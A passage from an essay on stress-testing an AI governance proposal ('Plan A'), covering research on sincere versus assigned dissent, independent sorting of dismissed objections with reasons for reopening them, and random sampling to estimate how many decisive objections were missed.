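An assigned critic seems to help a group less than a sincere one. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared groups containing someone who really disagreed with the majority to groups containing one of three kinds of role-playing devil's advocate. The groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than any of the others. In a related experiment published the same year, Nemeth and other colleagues found that a devil's advocate tended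 to make people think of more arguments for the view they already held.

These findings are compatible, because Schwenk compared an assigned critic with no critic and Nemeth compared an assigned critic with a sincere one. They suggest that Plan A would benefit more from an hour with Soares than from a colleague's imitation of him. But a sincere critic may be wrong, and Nemeth measured the number and quality of people's ideas, not whether groups with a dissenter went on to choose the right plan.

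### Checking the objections you set aside

The simplest safeguard is to have the objections sorted by someone other than the author who knows the subject but won't gain from the plan's success. Anthropic's new policy has a similar requirement: in some circumstances, outside reviewers without major conflicts of interest must review its risk reports. When Anthropic announced this, its models didn't yet require such a review, so it was only running pilots. An independent sorter will misunderstand some objections that the author would have recognised at once, so the author should be able to comment on the results but not change them.

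Whoever sorts the objections should write down why they set each one aside and what would make them reconsider it. In 2023 the record might have looked like this.

| Objection | Reason for setting it aside | Reopen it if |
|---|---|---|
| Companies won't keep a promise to pause | Not examined; fits every voluntary policy | Anyone proposes relying on the promise instead of a law, or a company weakens its conditions |
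| Governments will never act together | Too vague to check | A critic names the agreement they would refuse, or they sign one |
| Diplomats would argue over the definitions | Probably true, but wouldn't change the choice | The arguing would outlast the time available |

The last column matters most because, without it, an objection that was rightly set aside stays set aside after the facts have changed. The record should also keep a running total of the harm described in objections that are true but too small to matter alone.

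You can estimate how many decisive objections were dismissed by assessing a random sample of the dismissed ones. If there are 400 and each takes two hours to assess, a sample of 40 would take 80 hours instead of 800. If two of the 40 are decisive, probably around 20 of the 400 are, and someone should sort them again. Finding none in the sample doesn't mean there are none. If 27 of the 400 were decisive, a sample of 40 would still miss all of them about 5% of the time. The people assessing the sample shouldn't know which objections were dismissed, so it helps to mix in some that weren't.

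Finally, critics should get a chance to make a generic objection more specific. "Companies won't keep their promises" could become "this policy lets a company continue if a rival is about to build the same thing, and a rival always will be." The critic can write that in a minute, and the drafters can check it by reading the clause. Some critics will do this if asked, as some of the ICLR reviewers did after getting feedback from a language model.

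There's little direct evidence that any of this leads to better AI strategies, and it all takes time away from the plan. For a small proposal, a second reader and a one-line reason for each dismissal may be enough. The random sample makes more sense for something like Plan A, where missing one decisive objection could be far worse than losing 80 hours.
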